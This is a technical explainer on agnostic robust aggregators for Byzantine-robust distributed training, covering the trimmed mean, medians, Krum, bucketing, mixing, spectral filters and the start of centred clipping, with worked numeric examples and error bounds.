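# Agnostic robust aggregators: combining workers' gradients with an error that shrinks as honest workers agree

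## How does a server combine gradients when some workers may lie?

An agnostic robust aggregator is a rule for combining the results of many machines that train one model together, when some of them may send false results. "Robust" means that false results can do only limited damage. "Agnostic" means that this limit tightens as the honest machines agree more closely, without anyone measuring beforehand how far apart they are. The idea belongs to a branch of machine learning called Byzantine-robust learning. Computer scientists call a component "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way at all.

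### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does on its data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

When the model is large or the data must stay where they are, many machines share this work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual arrangement, in which one server keeps the parameters and n workers compute gradients. At the start of a round the server sends every worker the current parameters x. Each worker draws a random batch of data, computes the gradient on that batch and sends it back. The server combines the n vectors v₁, …, vₙ into one by some rule F, and takes a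 step of size γ:

new x = old x − γ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

Then the next round begins. F is usually the plain average, which works well if every worker is reliable, because the random errors of the separate batches partly cancel.

Averaging is a very bad choice if even one worker lies. Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter, and four of them send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5, which average 1.0. If the fifth sends −54, the average of all five becomes (4 − 54)/5 = −10, and the server takes a step in the wrong direction that is ten times too long. The fifth worker could produce any other average just as easily, by multiplying the target by five and subtracting the sum of what the others sent. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this attack works in any number of dimensions and against any weighted average with non-zero weights. Giving the lying worker a weight of zero would stop the attack,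 but the server would first have to identify that worker.

A worker can send a wrong gradient without being malicious. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error and that number corrupts the gradients. The paper cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect a training run every week or two. Other workers may be strangers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet in a run deliberately open to anyone. The system scored contributions by whether they lowered the loss, and rescaled them relative to their median length so that no single participant could dominate the sum.

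### The honest mean and the spread around it

An honest worker follows the protocol and sends its true gradient. An attacker, which may be a faulty chip or a saboteur, can send anything. Of the n workers, f are attackers, and their share δ = f/n must stay below one half because a majority of attackers could pose as the honest group. The standard analysis assumes that attackers know the server's rule, see the honest vectors before choosing their own, and can act together. The server is trustworthy but does not know which workers are honest.

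The server should ideally output the honest mean, the average of the honest workers' vectors, which is 1.0 in the example. It can only approximate this mean because it cannot identify the honest workers. The aggregation error is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean. The plain average above was −10, so its error is 121.

How close a rule can get to the honest mean depends on how far apart the honest vectors are. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) measures this spread by ρ², the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The four honest numbers above form six pairs, with an average squared distance of 0.28. Other papers use the average squared distance to the honest mean, which here is 0.105. With many workers, the second figure is nearly half the first, so constants from papers that use different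 measures need converting before comparison.

Honest vectors differ for two reasons. The first is sampling noise: each worker sees only a random batch, and another batch would have given a slightly different gradient. Its size, σ², is the expected squared distance between a worker's batch gradient and the gradient on all of that worker's data. The second is data heterogeneity. A hospital with mostly elderly patients and a children's hospital would send different gradients even if each used every record it had. The size of this part, ζ², is the average squared distance between the honest workers' full gradients and the mean of those gradients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, build their analysis on these two quantities. If the noise is independent from worker to worker, the parts add up to roughly

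ρ² ≈ 2σ² + 2ζ²

The distinction matters in practice because larger batches reduce only the noise. If σ² = 4 and ζ² = 1, the spread is 10. Batches sixteen times as large reduce σ² to 0.25 and the spread to 2.5, but no batch size can bring the spread below 2. Worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its past gradients, also reduces the noise but not the heterogeneity.

A single number ζ² is crude because it has to cover the whole of training. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) instead uses a common bound with two terms. The average squared distance of the honest workers' full gradients to their mean is at most G² plus a second term, B² times the squared length of that mean. The second term vanishes at the optimum because the mean gradient is zero there, so G² alone bounds the remaining disagreement.

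### Four standard rules

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the average, but four keep coming up. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a paper about hospitals that train a shared model, still lists all four among its standard defences.

The coordinate-wise median outputs the middle of the workers' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurately a model can learn with each method.

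The geometric median treats each vector as a single point and outputs the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The average minimises the total squared distance, so a distant vector can pull it very hard. Without the square, a distant vector pulls no harder than a near one. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, turned this into a practical rule for training across phones and similar devices.

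Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which scores each worker's vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the vector with the lowest score. Krum works because it counts only near neighbours. If the score counted every vector, two attackers could defeat it. One would send a distant vector to pull the overall average away, and the other would send that average, which always has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the vectors.

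The trimmed mean and Krum both have f in their recipe. The server seldom knows the true f, so it puts in an assumed number of attackers. With that number set to one, the rules give these results on the earlier example, first for the crude lie of −54 and then for a subtler one:

| Rule | Fifth worker sends −54 | Fifth worker sends 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10 | 0.93 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
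| Trimmed mean | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Geometric median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.65 |

(The two medians coincide because the example has only one parameter.)

### Hiding among the honest vectors

Against −54, all four robust rules land within 0.17 of the honest mean. The lie in the second column, 0.65, is more worrying. It is close to the honest 0.6 and not far from 0.9, so its Krum score is 0.065, lower than the best honest score of 0.0725. Krum therefore returns the attacker's value, and its aggregation error is about twelve times its error against −54. The server could not have identified 0.65 as false by inspecting the values more closely, because it falls within the honest range of 0.6 to 1.5.

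An attacker who wants to do lasting harm will therefore send gradients that fall within the spread of the honest workers' gradients, or just outside it. Yin and colleagues likewise note that in real training, moderate false values are hard to detect, and even a few machines sending them can reduce accuracy a good deal.

The spread of the honest values also limits how much error an attacker can cause. If the honest values were ten times closer to their mean, at 0.96, 0.99, 1.0 and 1.05, the matching lie would be 0.965. Krum would still select it, but both the spread ρ² and the error would be a hundredth of what they were. If the attacker still sent 0.65, that value would be far from the honest ones, and Krum would output 0.99 instead. Karimireddy and colleagues show in *Learning from History* that for some sets of honest vectors, every possible rule has an error of at least the order of δρ².

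Attackers are even harder to detect when honest workers hold different data. A vector unlike all the others may come from an attacker, or from an honest worker with rare and valuable data. Karimireddy and colleagues argue in the bucketing paper that the server cannot tell these cases apart, so discarding the vector may lose the rare data and keeping it may let an attacker influence the combined gradient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude from this that any guarantee must assume some limit on how much honest workers differ.

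Experiments in this field mostly use a small stock of attacks:

- Bit flipping: the attacker sends its gradient with the sign reversed, as a hardware fault might.
- Label flipping: the worker computes its gradient correctly but on falsified labels. In tests on handwritten digits, a digit y typically gets the label 9 − y.
- Small shifts hidden in the noise: the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values and send the mean shifted by a small multiple of that deviation, an attack that Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, introduced.
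- Inner-product manipulation: the attackers send a negative multiple of the honest mean, so that the combined vector points away from the true gradient.
- Copying one honest worker, or "mimic": all attackers repeat the same honest worker's vector, which gives that worker's data too much weight. Every vector the server receives is then a genuine gradient.

Inner-product manipulation shows how even a small error can be too large. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers who send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, so the server steps in the wrong direction even though the squared error is only 0.04. An error of that size would matter little early in training, when the honest mean might be 5. But the true gradient approaches zero as training converges and eventually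 becomes smaller than any fixed error, so the error must shrink too if the server is to keep making progress.

### A spread that does not stand still

Whether the error can fall depends on the spread, ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues treat the attackers' share as constant through a training run but note that ρ² keeps changing. Xia and colleagues faced a similar problem in detecting faulty chips. Their detector compares each machine with the median of the others, but the normal differences between machines shift with the data and with the progress of training, so a fixed reference can become outdated. They therefore judge each deviation against a window of recent ones.

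A rule with a preset cut-off might discard every vector more than 0.5 away from a reference point near the honest mean. When honest vectors typically lie 5 apart, this rule discards most of them. When they lie 0.05 apart, it keeps them all, but it also accepts an attacker's vector up to 0.5 from the reference point, ten times the typical distance between honest vectors. A wider cut-off would discard fewer honest vectors in the first case but give attackers more room in the second. Asking the workers how far apart they are doesn't help, because the attackers would answer too. The server therefore needs a rule that works when the spread changes during training and it has no trustworthy figure for that spread.

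## What does an agnostic robust aggregator promise, and what must it still be told?

An agnostic robust aggregator keeps its error below a constant times the attackers' share times the spread of the honest workers' gradients. The server can run it without knowing the spread, but may still need to know the attackers' share. Karimireddy and colleagues stated the error bound in *Learning from History* (2021) and added the condition about the spread in the 2022 version of the bucketing paper.

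### The bound and its limits

The 2021 definition starts with n random vectors. At least (1 − δ)n of them are honest and independent of one another, and the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ². A rule is a robust aggregator if, for every δ up to some limit δₘₐₓ,

expected aggregation error ≤ c · δ · ρ²

The limit δₘₐₓ is the breakdown point, the largest share of attackers that the rule can withstand, and it can never exceed one half. Each rule has its own constant c, and a smaller c means a more accurate rule. The expectation is over the randomness in the honest vectors and any randomness in the rule.

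The error bound is zero in two extreme cases, so the rule must be exact in both. If δ is zero, it must return the average of all the vectors. If ρ is zero, the honest vectors are identical and it must return that shared vector. The second case is easy, because the server only has to look for the vector that more than half of the workers sent.

Between these extremes, the bound falls much faster with the distance between honest vectors than with the attackers' share. With δ = 0.2 and c = 1, reducing ρ from 10 to 1 lowers the bound from 0.2 × 100 = 20 to 0.2, while halving the attackers' share would only lower it from 20 to 10.

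The 2021 definition allows the server to use ρ, and knowing it helps a great deal. Suppose the server knows that no honest vector is longer than ρ. It can then shorten every longer vector to length ρ and take the average. The honest vectors stay unchanged, and the attackers can move the average only by a distance of order δρ. The error is then of order δ²ρ², which is smaller than the definition requires. But this works only if the server has the right value of ρ, which it may not know during training.

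The 2022 definition keeps the bound and adds that the rule "does not need to know ρ² (only δ)". *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) likewise calls a rule that meets the bound a robust aggregator, and calls it agnostic if the server can also compute it without knowing the variance. The bucketing paper rules out centred clipping with a preset radius because it fails this requirement.

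### Three things the server may not know

The word "agnostic" is easy to misread because a server might not know who the attackers are, how many there are, or how far apart the honest vectors lie.

Every rule discussed so far works without knowing who the attackers are. If the server knew, it would average the other workers' gradients. Some methods get closer to knowing by using a small clean dataset on the server to give each worker a trust score. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) leaves such methods out of its analysis because a clean dataset is often unavailable.

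"Agnostic" means only that the rule must work without being told the spread, ρ². The definition still lets it be told the number of attackers, and the bucketing paper explicitly allows it to take δ as an input. Unlike ρ², δ stays constant during training.

The δ in the bound is also an upper limit on the fraction of attackers, since the definition requires *at least* (1 − δ)n honest vectors. The server therefore needs a value no lower than the true fraction. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) calls this value prior knowledge about the problem and notes that the accuracy of most robust rules depends on it. If one of 20 workers is an attacker but the server allows for four, the error bound is 0.2cρ² instead of 0.05cρ². *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proved that some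 of that loss is unavoidable for any rule built to withstand the larger number.

### A definition that covers every set of vectors

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a different condition, which has since become the usual one. It involves no probabilities. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors whatever and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − mean of S‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the vectors in S to their mean)

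The number κ is the robustness coefficient, which Gaucher and colleagues write as ν. The condition has to hold for every group S because the server cannot tell which group is honest.

With f = 1, the trimmed mean of the five values from the earlier example (0.6, 0.65, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5) is 0.85. If 0.65 is the false value, the honest mean is 1.0, the squared error is 0.0225 and the honest values' average squared distance to their mean is 0.105, so the ratio of error to spread is 0.21. If 1.5 is the false value, the ratio is 0.14. The ratio is largest, at 0.28, if 0.6 is the false value. For the trimmed mean to be (1, κ)-robust, κ must be at least as large as this largest ratio and the largest ratio for every other set of five vectors.

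In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define κ* as the largest ratio that any set of vectors can produce, excluding sets whose honest vectors are identical. Each rule therefore has a single coefficient. Under the earlier definition, a rule that is (f, κ)-robust for one κ is also (f, κ)-robust for every larger κ, so a published coefficient may overstate the possible error. Bareilles and colleagues found that some coefficients previously described as tight were loose.

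The spread on the right-hand side of the condition is determined by the vectors themselves, and the same κ must work whether they lie 10 apart or 0.01 apart. A rule that meets the condition with f as its only setting is therefore agnostic about the spread.

Converting between the two definitions is simple. Allouah and colleagues show that an (f, κ)-robust rule meets the earlier bound with

c = κn / (2f)

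The factor of 2 converts between the two measures of spread. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) gives the exact relation for h honest workers, cδ = (κ/2)(1 − 1/h). With four honest workers, cδ = (3/8)κ, so the 0.28 in the first example becomes 0.105.

The 2021 bound must shrink in proportion to the attackers' share, whereas an (f, κ)-robust rule may have a κ that stays the same however few attackers there are. For such a rule, the c given by the conversion grows without limit as f/n falls.

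This happens with some of the standard rules. Suppose 500 honest workers send −1, another 500 send +1, and a single attacker sends +1. The honest values have a mean of 0, and their average squared distance from it is 1. The median of all 1,001 values is +1, so its squared error is also 1 and κ must be at least 1. The median would meet the 2021 bound only with a c of about 500. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and outputs 1/999, a squared error of about one millionth. Allouah and colleagues use a similar example to prove that κ is at least 1/3 for the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum with even one attacker.

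Their guarantees for larger groups follow the same pattern. For the trimmed mean they prove a coefficient of

κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

With 100 workers, this is 0.84 for ten attackers and 0.06 for one. For Krum they prove 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which falls only from 6.75 to 6.06. Bareilles and colleagues reduced the factor 6 to about 5.83, but also proved that Krum's coefficient cannot go below 0.98 with one attacker among 100. By itself, Krum therefore meets only half of the original promise, because its error shrinks with the spread but hardly shrinks when there are fewer attackers.

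### Why no rule can remove the error

Both definitions allow some error whenever there are attackers and the honest vectors differ, and no rule can eliminate it. The proofs construct two situations in which the server receives the same vectors but the honest mean is different. The rule must give the same output in both, so that output is wrong in at least one.

Allouah and colleagues do this with zeros and ones. Suppose five workers send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and one of them is an attacker. If the attacker sent the 1, the honest vectors are identical and an (f, κ)-robust rule must output exactly 0. But the attacker may be one of the workers that sent 0. The honest values are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.25, and the output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625. The average squared distance to the mean is 0.1875, so κ must be at least 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3. The same argument with n − f zeros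 and f ones gives, for every rule,

κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

When attackers are rare, this minimum is close to their share δ. It grows quickly as they approach half of the workers. With 100 workers, it is 0.125 for ten attackers, 2 for forty and 24.5 for forty-nine. At fifty, no finite κ is possible. If half of the workers send 0 and half send 1, either half could be the honest group, and the rule would have to output both values.

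Existing rules come fairly near this minimum. Gaucher and colleagues analyse a rule related to centred clipping, with a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f). For ten attackers among 100 workers, that is 0.29. The minimum is 0.125, and the coefficient proved for the trimmed mean is 0.84.

*Learning from History* proves the bound in terms of ρ² in a similar way. Suppose a server with 20 workers allows for δ = 0.2, and ρ is 10. In one situation, all 20 workers are honest, and each draws the value 22.4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If two of them draw 22.4, the honest mean is 2.24. In the other situation, every honest worker holds 0, and two attackers send 22.4. In both cases the server receives eighteen zeros and two values of 22.4. Its best compromise is to output 1.12, which gives a squared error of about 1.25 in either case.

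In general, the large value is ρ/√δ and each worker draws it with probability δ/2. The squared distance between the two possible means is then δρ²/4, so the unavoidable error is of order δρ². This matches the definition's bound up to a constant, so no aggregator can guarantee an error that shrinks faster in δ or ρ.

Recruiting more workers doesn't help either, because this result doesn't depend on n. With 2,000 workers, of whom 200 send 22.4, the same two explanations are possible and the gap between them is the same.

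### A preset count is not a preset distance

The trimmed mean and a fixed-threshold rule respond very differently when honest workers come to agree. They can look alike because the trimmed mean also needs a number from the server, which is how many values to drop at each end.

The table below compares them on the four honest values from the first example and on the same values moved closer to their mean of 1.0. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end. The fixed-threshold rule is the earlier one with a cut-off of 0.5, and it averages the values it keeps. Its reference point is exactly the honest mean, which favors the rule. Each entry is the largest squared error that one attacker can cause.

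| Honest values | Trimmed mean | Cut-off at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 0.96, 0.99, 1.0, 1.05 | 0.00028 | 0.010 |
| 0.996, 0.999, 1.0, 1.005 | 0.0000028 | 0.010 |

In the first row, the preset distance suits the data, and the fixed-threshold rule does better. In the other rows, its error stays the same because the attacker can still send 0.5 and have it counted. The ratio of the error to the honest values' average squared distance rises from about 0.1 to 10 and then to 950. This ratio keeps rising as the honest values converge, so no finite κ can bound it.

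The trimmed mean's error falls a hundredfold at each step without any change to its setting. The rule drops the lowest and highest values wherever they lie. If the attacker sends an extreme value, the rule drops it together with the honest value at the opposite end, which shifts the result. In the first row, any false value of 0.6 or less leaves 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.83. But every remaining value lies within the range of the honest ones, and that range narrows as the honest workers come to agree. Krum behaves the same way because it compares the workers' distances with one another, not with a fixed number. Both rules still need a reasonable value for f, but the server can set it once if the attackers are the same workers throughout training, as the standard analysis assumes.

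## How do medians and similar rules meet the promise?

The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, Krum and the trimmed mean all adapt to the spread because they compare the workers' vectors only with one another. The trimmed mean also meets the rest of the definition. Krum and the two medians do not meet it when there are few attackers, but a server can fix this by averaging vectors in groups before applying the rule.

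### Why the error follows the spread

Like the trimmed mean and Krum, the two medians have an error that scales with the spread, because sorting values and comparing distances involve no fixed unit of length. If every vector becomes ten times as long, so does each rule's output. The aggregation error and ρ² both grow a hundredfold, so their ratio stays the same.

Besides scaling in this way, a robust rule needs an upper limit on the ratio of its error to the spread. The plain average scales this way too but has no such limit, because one attacker can make its error any multiple of the spread. Allouah and colleagues proved that each of the four rules has a limit whenever attackers are a minority.

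### A large error with no attackers

The definition requires the exact average when there are no attackers, but Krum and the medians can return something far from it. Karimireddy and colleagues show this in the bucketing paper with an example where nearly equal numbers of workers hold +1 and −1. If there are 21 honest workers, and eleven send −1 while ten send +1, the mean is about −0.05, but Krum and both medians return −1, which gives a squared error of 0.91.

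These rules are designed to find a typical vector, and here there isn't one. In real training, they end up favouring whatever data most workers hold. The same paper reports that models trained with these rules on a set of handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, learned little beyond the two or three most common.

The trimmed mean avoids this problem because it averages all the values it keeps, and it keeps every value when f = 0. Its robustness coefficient converts to c = 4.2 with ten attackers among 100 workers and c = 3.1 with one. Since c stays bounded as attackers become rarer, the trimmed mean is an agnostic robust aggregator without modification.

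### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues repair the other rules by making the vectors more alike first. Their method, bucketing, has three steps:

1. The server shuffles the n vectors at random.
2. It divides them into groups of s and averages each group.
3. It applies Krum or a median to the group averages.

Differences between honest workers partly cancel within a group, and the spread between groups of honest workers is ρ²/s by the paper's main lemma. But one attacker contaminates its whole group. Each attacker belongs to only one group, so at most f of the n/s groups are contaminated, a share of at most sδ.

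Suppose two of 20 workers are attackers and the server averages gradients in groups of four. At most two of the five group averages are contaminated. The contaminated share can rise from 0.1 to 0.4, but the spread between clean groups is only a quarter of the spread between workers. Clean groups are still the majority, so a median works. Groups of five would be too large, because there would be only four groups and the attackers could contaminate half of them.

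Grouping can reduce the error considerably. If nine of the 18 honest workers send +1, the other nine send −1, and both attackers send enormous positive numbers, the median of all 20 values is +1, which gives a squared error of 1. Using random groups of four reduces the expected squared error to 0.24.

The theorem in the bucketing paper sets the group size to δₘₐₓ/δ, rounded down, where δₘₐₓ is the largest contaminated share that the chosen rule should withstand. Fewer attackers therefore allow larger groups. If there are none, all workers can form a single group, and the output is the plain average, as the definition requires.

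This formula also requires the server to supply a value for δ, even with a median, which has no settings of its own. If the server assumed one attacker among the 20 workers when there were two, it might choose groups of nine. That would make three groups, two of nine and one of two, and the attackers could contaminate two of the three.

### Why the geometric median stays close

The proof for the geometric median shows why a false gradient has little effect even when it is far from the honest ones. Let x̄ be the mean of the honest gradients and y* the point with the smallest total distance to the group averages. Suppose g groups are clean and b are contaminated.

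Imagine moving from x̄ to y*, a distance of ‖y* − x̄‖. The distance to a contaminated average can fall by at most the length of the move, however far away that average lies. The distance to a clean average yᵢ must rise by at least ‖y* − x̄‖ − 2‖yᵢ − x̄‖, by the triangle inequality. The total cannot rise, because y* has the smallest total distance of any point. Adding up the changes therefore gives

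(g − b) · ‖y* − x̄‖ ≤ 2 · (sum of the clean averages' distances to x̄)

The bound depends on how many averages are contaminated but not on their positions. It also holds without bucketing, when every group is a single worker. In the first example, the distances of the four honest values, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5, from their mean add up to 1.0. With one attacker, the geometric median can be at most 2 × 1.0/(4 − 1) = 0.67 from the honest mean, whatever the attacker sends. The actual distance was 0.10.

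To get the theorem, let the contaminated share be at most δₘₐₓ = 1/2 − ν, where ν is the margin below one half. Then g − b is at least 2ν times the number of groups. Squaring the inequality and taking expectations gives an error of at most 1/ν² times the spread between clean groups. Bucketing has reduced that spread to δρ²/δₘₐₓ, so

expected aggregation error ≤ δρ² / (ν²(1/2 − ν))

Karimireddy and colleagues print the constant as 1/(ν(1/2 − ν)), but the last step of their proof appears to omit a factor of 1/ν. With δₘₐₓ = 0.4, the corrected constant is 250 and the printed one is 25. The aggregator's error is still of order δρ², so the theorem's main conclusion still holds. The constant for the coordinate-wise median contains the same slip, which the table below corrects.

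| Rule after bucketing | Limit on δₘₐₓ | Constant c (ν is the margin below the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1/4 | 4/(3ν(1/4 − ν)) |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | 1/(ν²(1/2 − ν)) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | d/(ν²(1/2 − ν)) |

The factor d in the last row is the number of parameters, and it would make the guarantee useless for a large model. It comes from a crude step in the proof, which allows each coordinate to vary as much as the whole vector. Allouah and colleagues instead bound the error in each coordinate by the variance of that coordinate. These variances add up to the variance of the whole vector, so the factor d disappears.

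Krum has a lower limit because it chooses its output after seeing all the vectors. The bound ρ² applies to two honest vectors picked in advance, but Krum could select the most unusual one. The farthest of m vectors can have an expected squared distance from the mean of order m times the typical value. According to the bucketing paper, the original analysis of Krum did not account for this. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the factor m by summing distances over all the neighbours of the selected vector, but their argument works only if fewer than a quarter of the groups are contaminated. Allouah and colleagues later proved a guarantee for a slightly modified Krum that holds for any minority of attackers.

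These constants also show when bucketing helps. For the geometric median with two attackers among 20 workers, the proof gives an error bound of 6.25ρ² without bucketing, 5.6ρ² with groups of two and 25ρ² with groups of four. Larger groups reduce the spread, but they also bring the share of contaminated groups close to one half, where the guarantee weakens quickly. With one attacker among 1,000 workers, groups of 166 reduce the bound from about 4ρ² to 0.054ρ². All these bounds are pessimistic. In the example with +1 and −1, the expected error with groups of four was 0.24, while the bound is above 50. Karimireddy and colleagues found groups of two sufficient in their experiments.

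### Nearest-neighbour mixing

The bucketing guarantee is an average over random groupings, so any given round can have a bad grouping. In the example with groups of four, about one grouping in ten still gives a median of +1. Allouah and colleagues object to this extra randomness, which remains even if every worker computes its gradient on all of its data. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself, and then applies Krum or a median to the n averages.

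When the four honest values are 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 and the attacker sends −54, each honest value's nearest neighbours are the other three. Mixing therefore changes all four to exactly 1.0, the honest mean, and Krum or the median then outputs 1.0. A subtler false value, 0.65, does more damage. Four of the five mixed values are then 0.79, because 0.65 takes the place of the honest 1.5 in their averages. Mixing improves Krum's output from 0.65 to 0.79 but worsens the median's from 0.90 to 0.79.

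Mixing helps most when attackers are rare. With 500 workers at −1, 500 at +1 and one attacker at +1, the median alone returns +1. After mixing, every value is either 0 or 0.002, and the median's squared error falls from 1 to 0.000004.

Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns a rule with robustness coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

The table gives the coefficient proved for each rule, with its value for 100 workers. The values after mixing come from this formula. The coordinate-wise median has the same coefficient as the geometric median.

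| Rule | κ | One attacker: alone | After mixing | Ten attackers: alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.06 | 0.57 | 6.75 | 6.89 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.08 | 0.41 | 5.06 | 5.39 |
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.01 | – | 0.125 | – |

Mixing improves the guarantees for Krum and the geometric median about tenfold with one attacker, but slightly worsens them with ten, because multiplying by the factor 8f/(n − f), which is then 0.89, does not make up for adding 1 to κ. Gaucher and colleagues describe a newer form of mixing with half that factor, which would bring Krum's κ down to 3.4 with ten attackers. For the trimmed mean, the formula that Allouah and colleagues proved shows no benefit from mixing with one attacker or ten, though they found that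 mixing considerably improved its accuracy in training. They suggest that a worst-case guarantee misses this benefit.

Mixing also takes a lot of computation, because the server has to compare every pair of vectors. The computation grows with dn², as Krum's does, whereas averaging random groups takes only about as much as the plain average. Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, avoid most of this work by reversing the order. The server first applies a robust rule to get a reference point, then averages the (1 − δ)n vectors nearest to that point, so it computes only n distances. The proven coefficient is 16δ(1 + κ), about twice that of mixing when attackers are rare. The method still adapts to how spread out the vectors are, because it discards a preset number of vectors rather than those beyond a preset distance.

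In *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering*, Yi, You and colleagues (2023) propose rules that don't need a separate repair step. One rule uses the point with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors. Computing this point exactly is intractable in general, but they prove that an efficient approximation comes within a constant factor of the best possible κ. They also describe two opposite kinds of attack and argue that no single rule is guaranteed to beat the plain average against both.

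All these repairs need f or δ, and an upper estimate will do.

### Filters for models with many parameters

The bounds so far measure spread as the honest vectors' total variance across all directions, but an attacker can concentrate its effort in one. Suppose 90 honest workers' vectors vary equally in 89 independent directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Their average squared distance to the mean is 89, so a rule with κ = 0.84 may have a squared error of about 75. All of that error could lie in a single direction, where the honest vectors' variance is only 1.

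A stronger guarantee replaces the total variance with the largest variance in any one direction (the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). In the example, it would limit the squared error to 0.84. One method achieves this guarantee up to a constant factor by examining every set of n − f vectors and averaging the set whose largest variance is smallest. With ten attackers among 100 workers, there are 17 trillion such sets.

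Filters reach a similar guarantee by reducing the influence of suspicious vectors step by step. Earlier filters needed a bound on the honest vectors' covariance, which a server rarely has. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, remove this requirement with a filter called CAF, short for "Covariance bound-Agnostic Filter". It needs only an upper bound on f and works as follows:

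1. Give every vector a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and find the direction in which the weighted vectors vary most.
3. If this largest variance is the smallest found so far, record the mean.
4. Score each vector by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and reduce its weight in proportion to its score. The vector with the highest score drops to a weight of zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the total weight falls below n − 2f, then output the recorded mean.

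The filter compares the variances from different rounds and keeps the mean from the round with the smallest one, so it doesn't need an absolute threshold for when a variance is too large.

CAF's robustness coefficient is

κ = 6f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

This coefficient is algebraically identical to the trimmed mean's. The whole theoretical gain therefore comes from multiplying κ by the largest variance in any one direction instead of the total variance. Since the largest variance never exceeds the total, CAF also meets the definition of an agnostic robust aggregator.

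According to the paper, the gain can be as large as a factor of d, the number of parameters. In most training runs, the number of workers limits the gain further, because the vectors of h honest workers can differ in at most h − 1 independent directions. With 90 honest workers, the gain is at most 89-fold, even for a model with billions of parameters. If the workers differ mainly in one direction, there is hardly any gain.

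The gain is greatest when honest vectors vary about equally in all directions, as they do when workers add noise to their gradients to protect private data. CAF was designed for this setting, where Allouah and colleagues show that replacing it with the trimmed mean makes the guaranteed error from the privacy noise about n times larger.

Finding the direction of greatest variance takes the most computation. A full covariance matrix has d² entries, which is 186 billion for the small network of 431,080 parameters used in the tests. The power method avoids building this matrix by finding the direction approximately through repeated multiplication. The computation then grows with fnd·log d, compared with nd for the plain average, and the guarantee changes only by a constant.

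Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, reduce the computation further with a filter called RandEigen. It finds the direction by a fast randomised method and replaces the preset threshold of older filters with a convergence check. Its running time is nearly proportional to nd. RandEigen ran about 15 times faster than an earlier filter on vectors with 1,000 entries, and more than 300 times faster on those with more than 8,000. With no attack, it reduced the trained model's accuracy by at most 2%. Its proof covers only attackers' shares below 1/12, whereas CAF's guarantee holds for any minority of attackers. In tests, RandEigen remained effective with a share of 0.2.

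## Is centred clipping an agnostic rule?

Centred clipping is not an agnostic rule, because the best setting depends on the spread of the honest vectors, which the server does not know. The rule limits how far each worker's vector can move the result, and the server has to choose that limit. With a well-chosen limit, the rule meets the error bound in the definition. If the server keeps one limit throughout training, attackers can cause an error that does not shrink as honest workers come to agree. A preset limit is still practical because it lets the server process each vector without looking at the others.

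### The algorithm

Karimireddy and colleagues introduced the rule in *Learning from History*. The server needs a reference point v, which serves as a guess at the honest mean, and a clipping radius τ. It then takes three steps:

1. Subtract v from each worker's vector to get that worker's offset.
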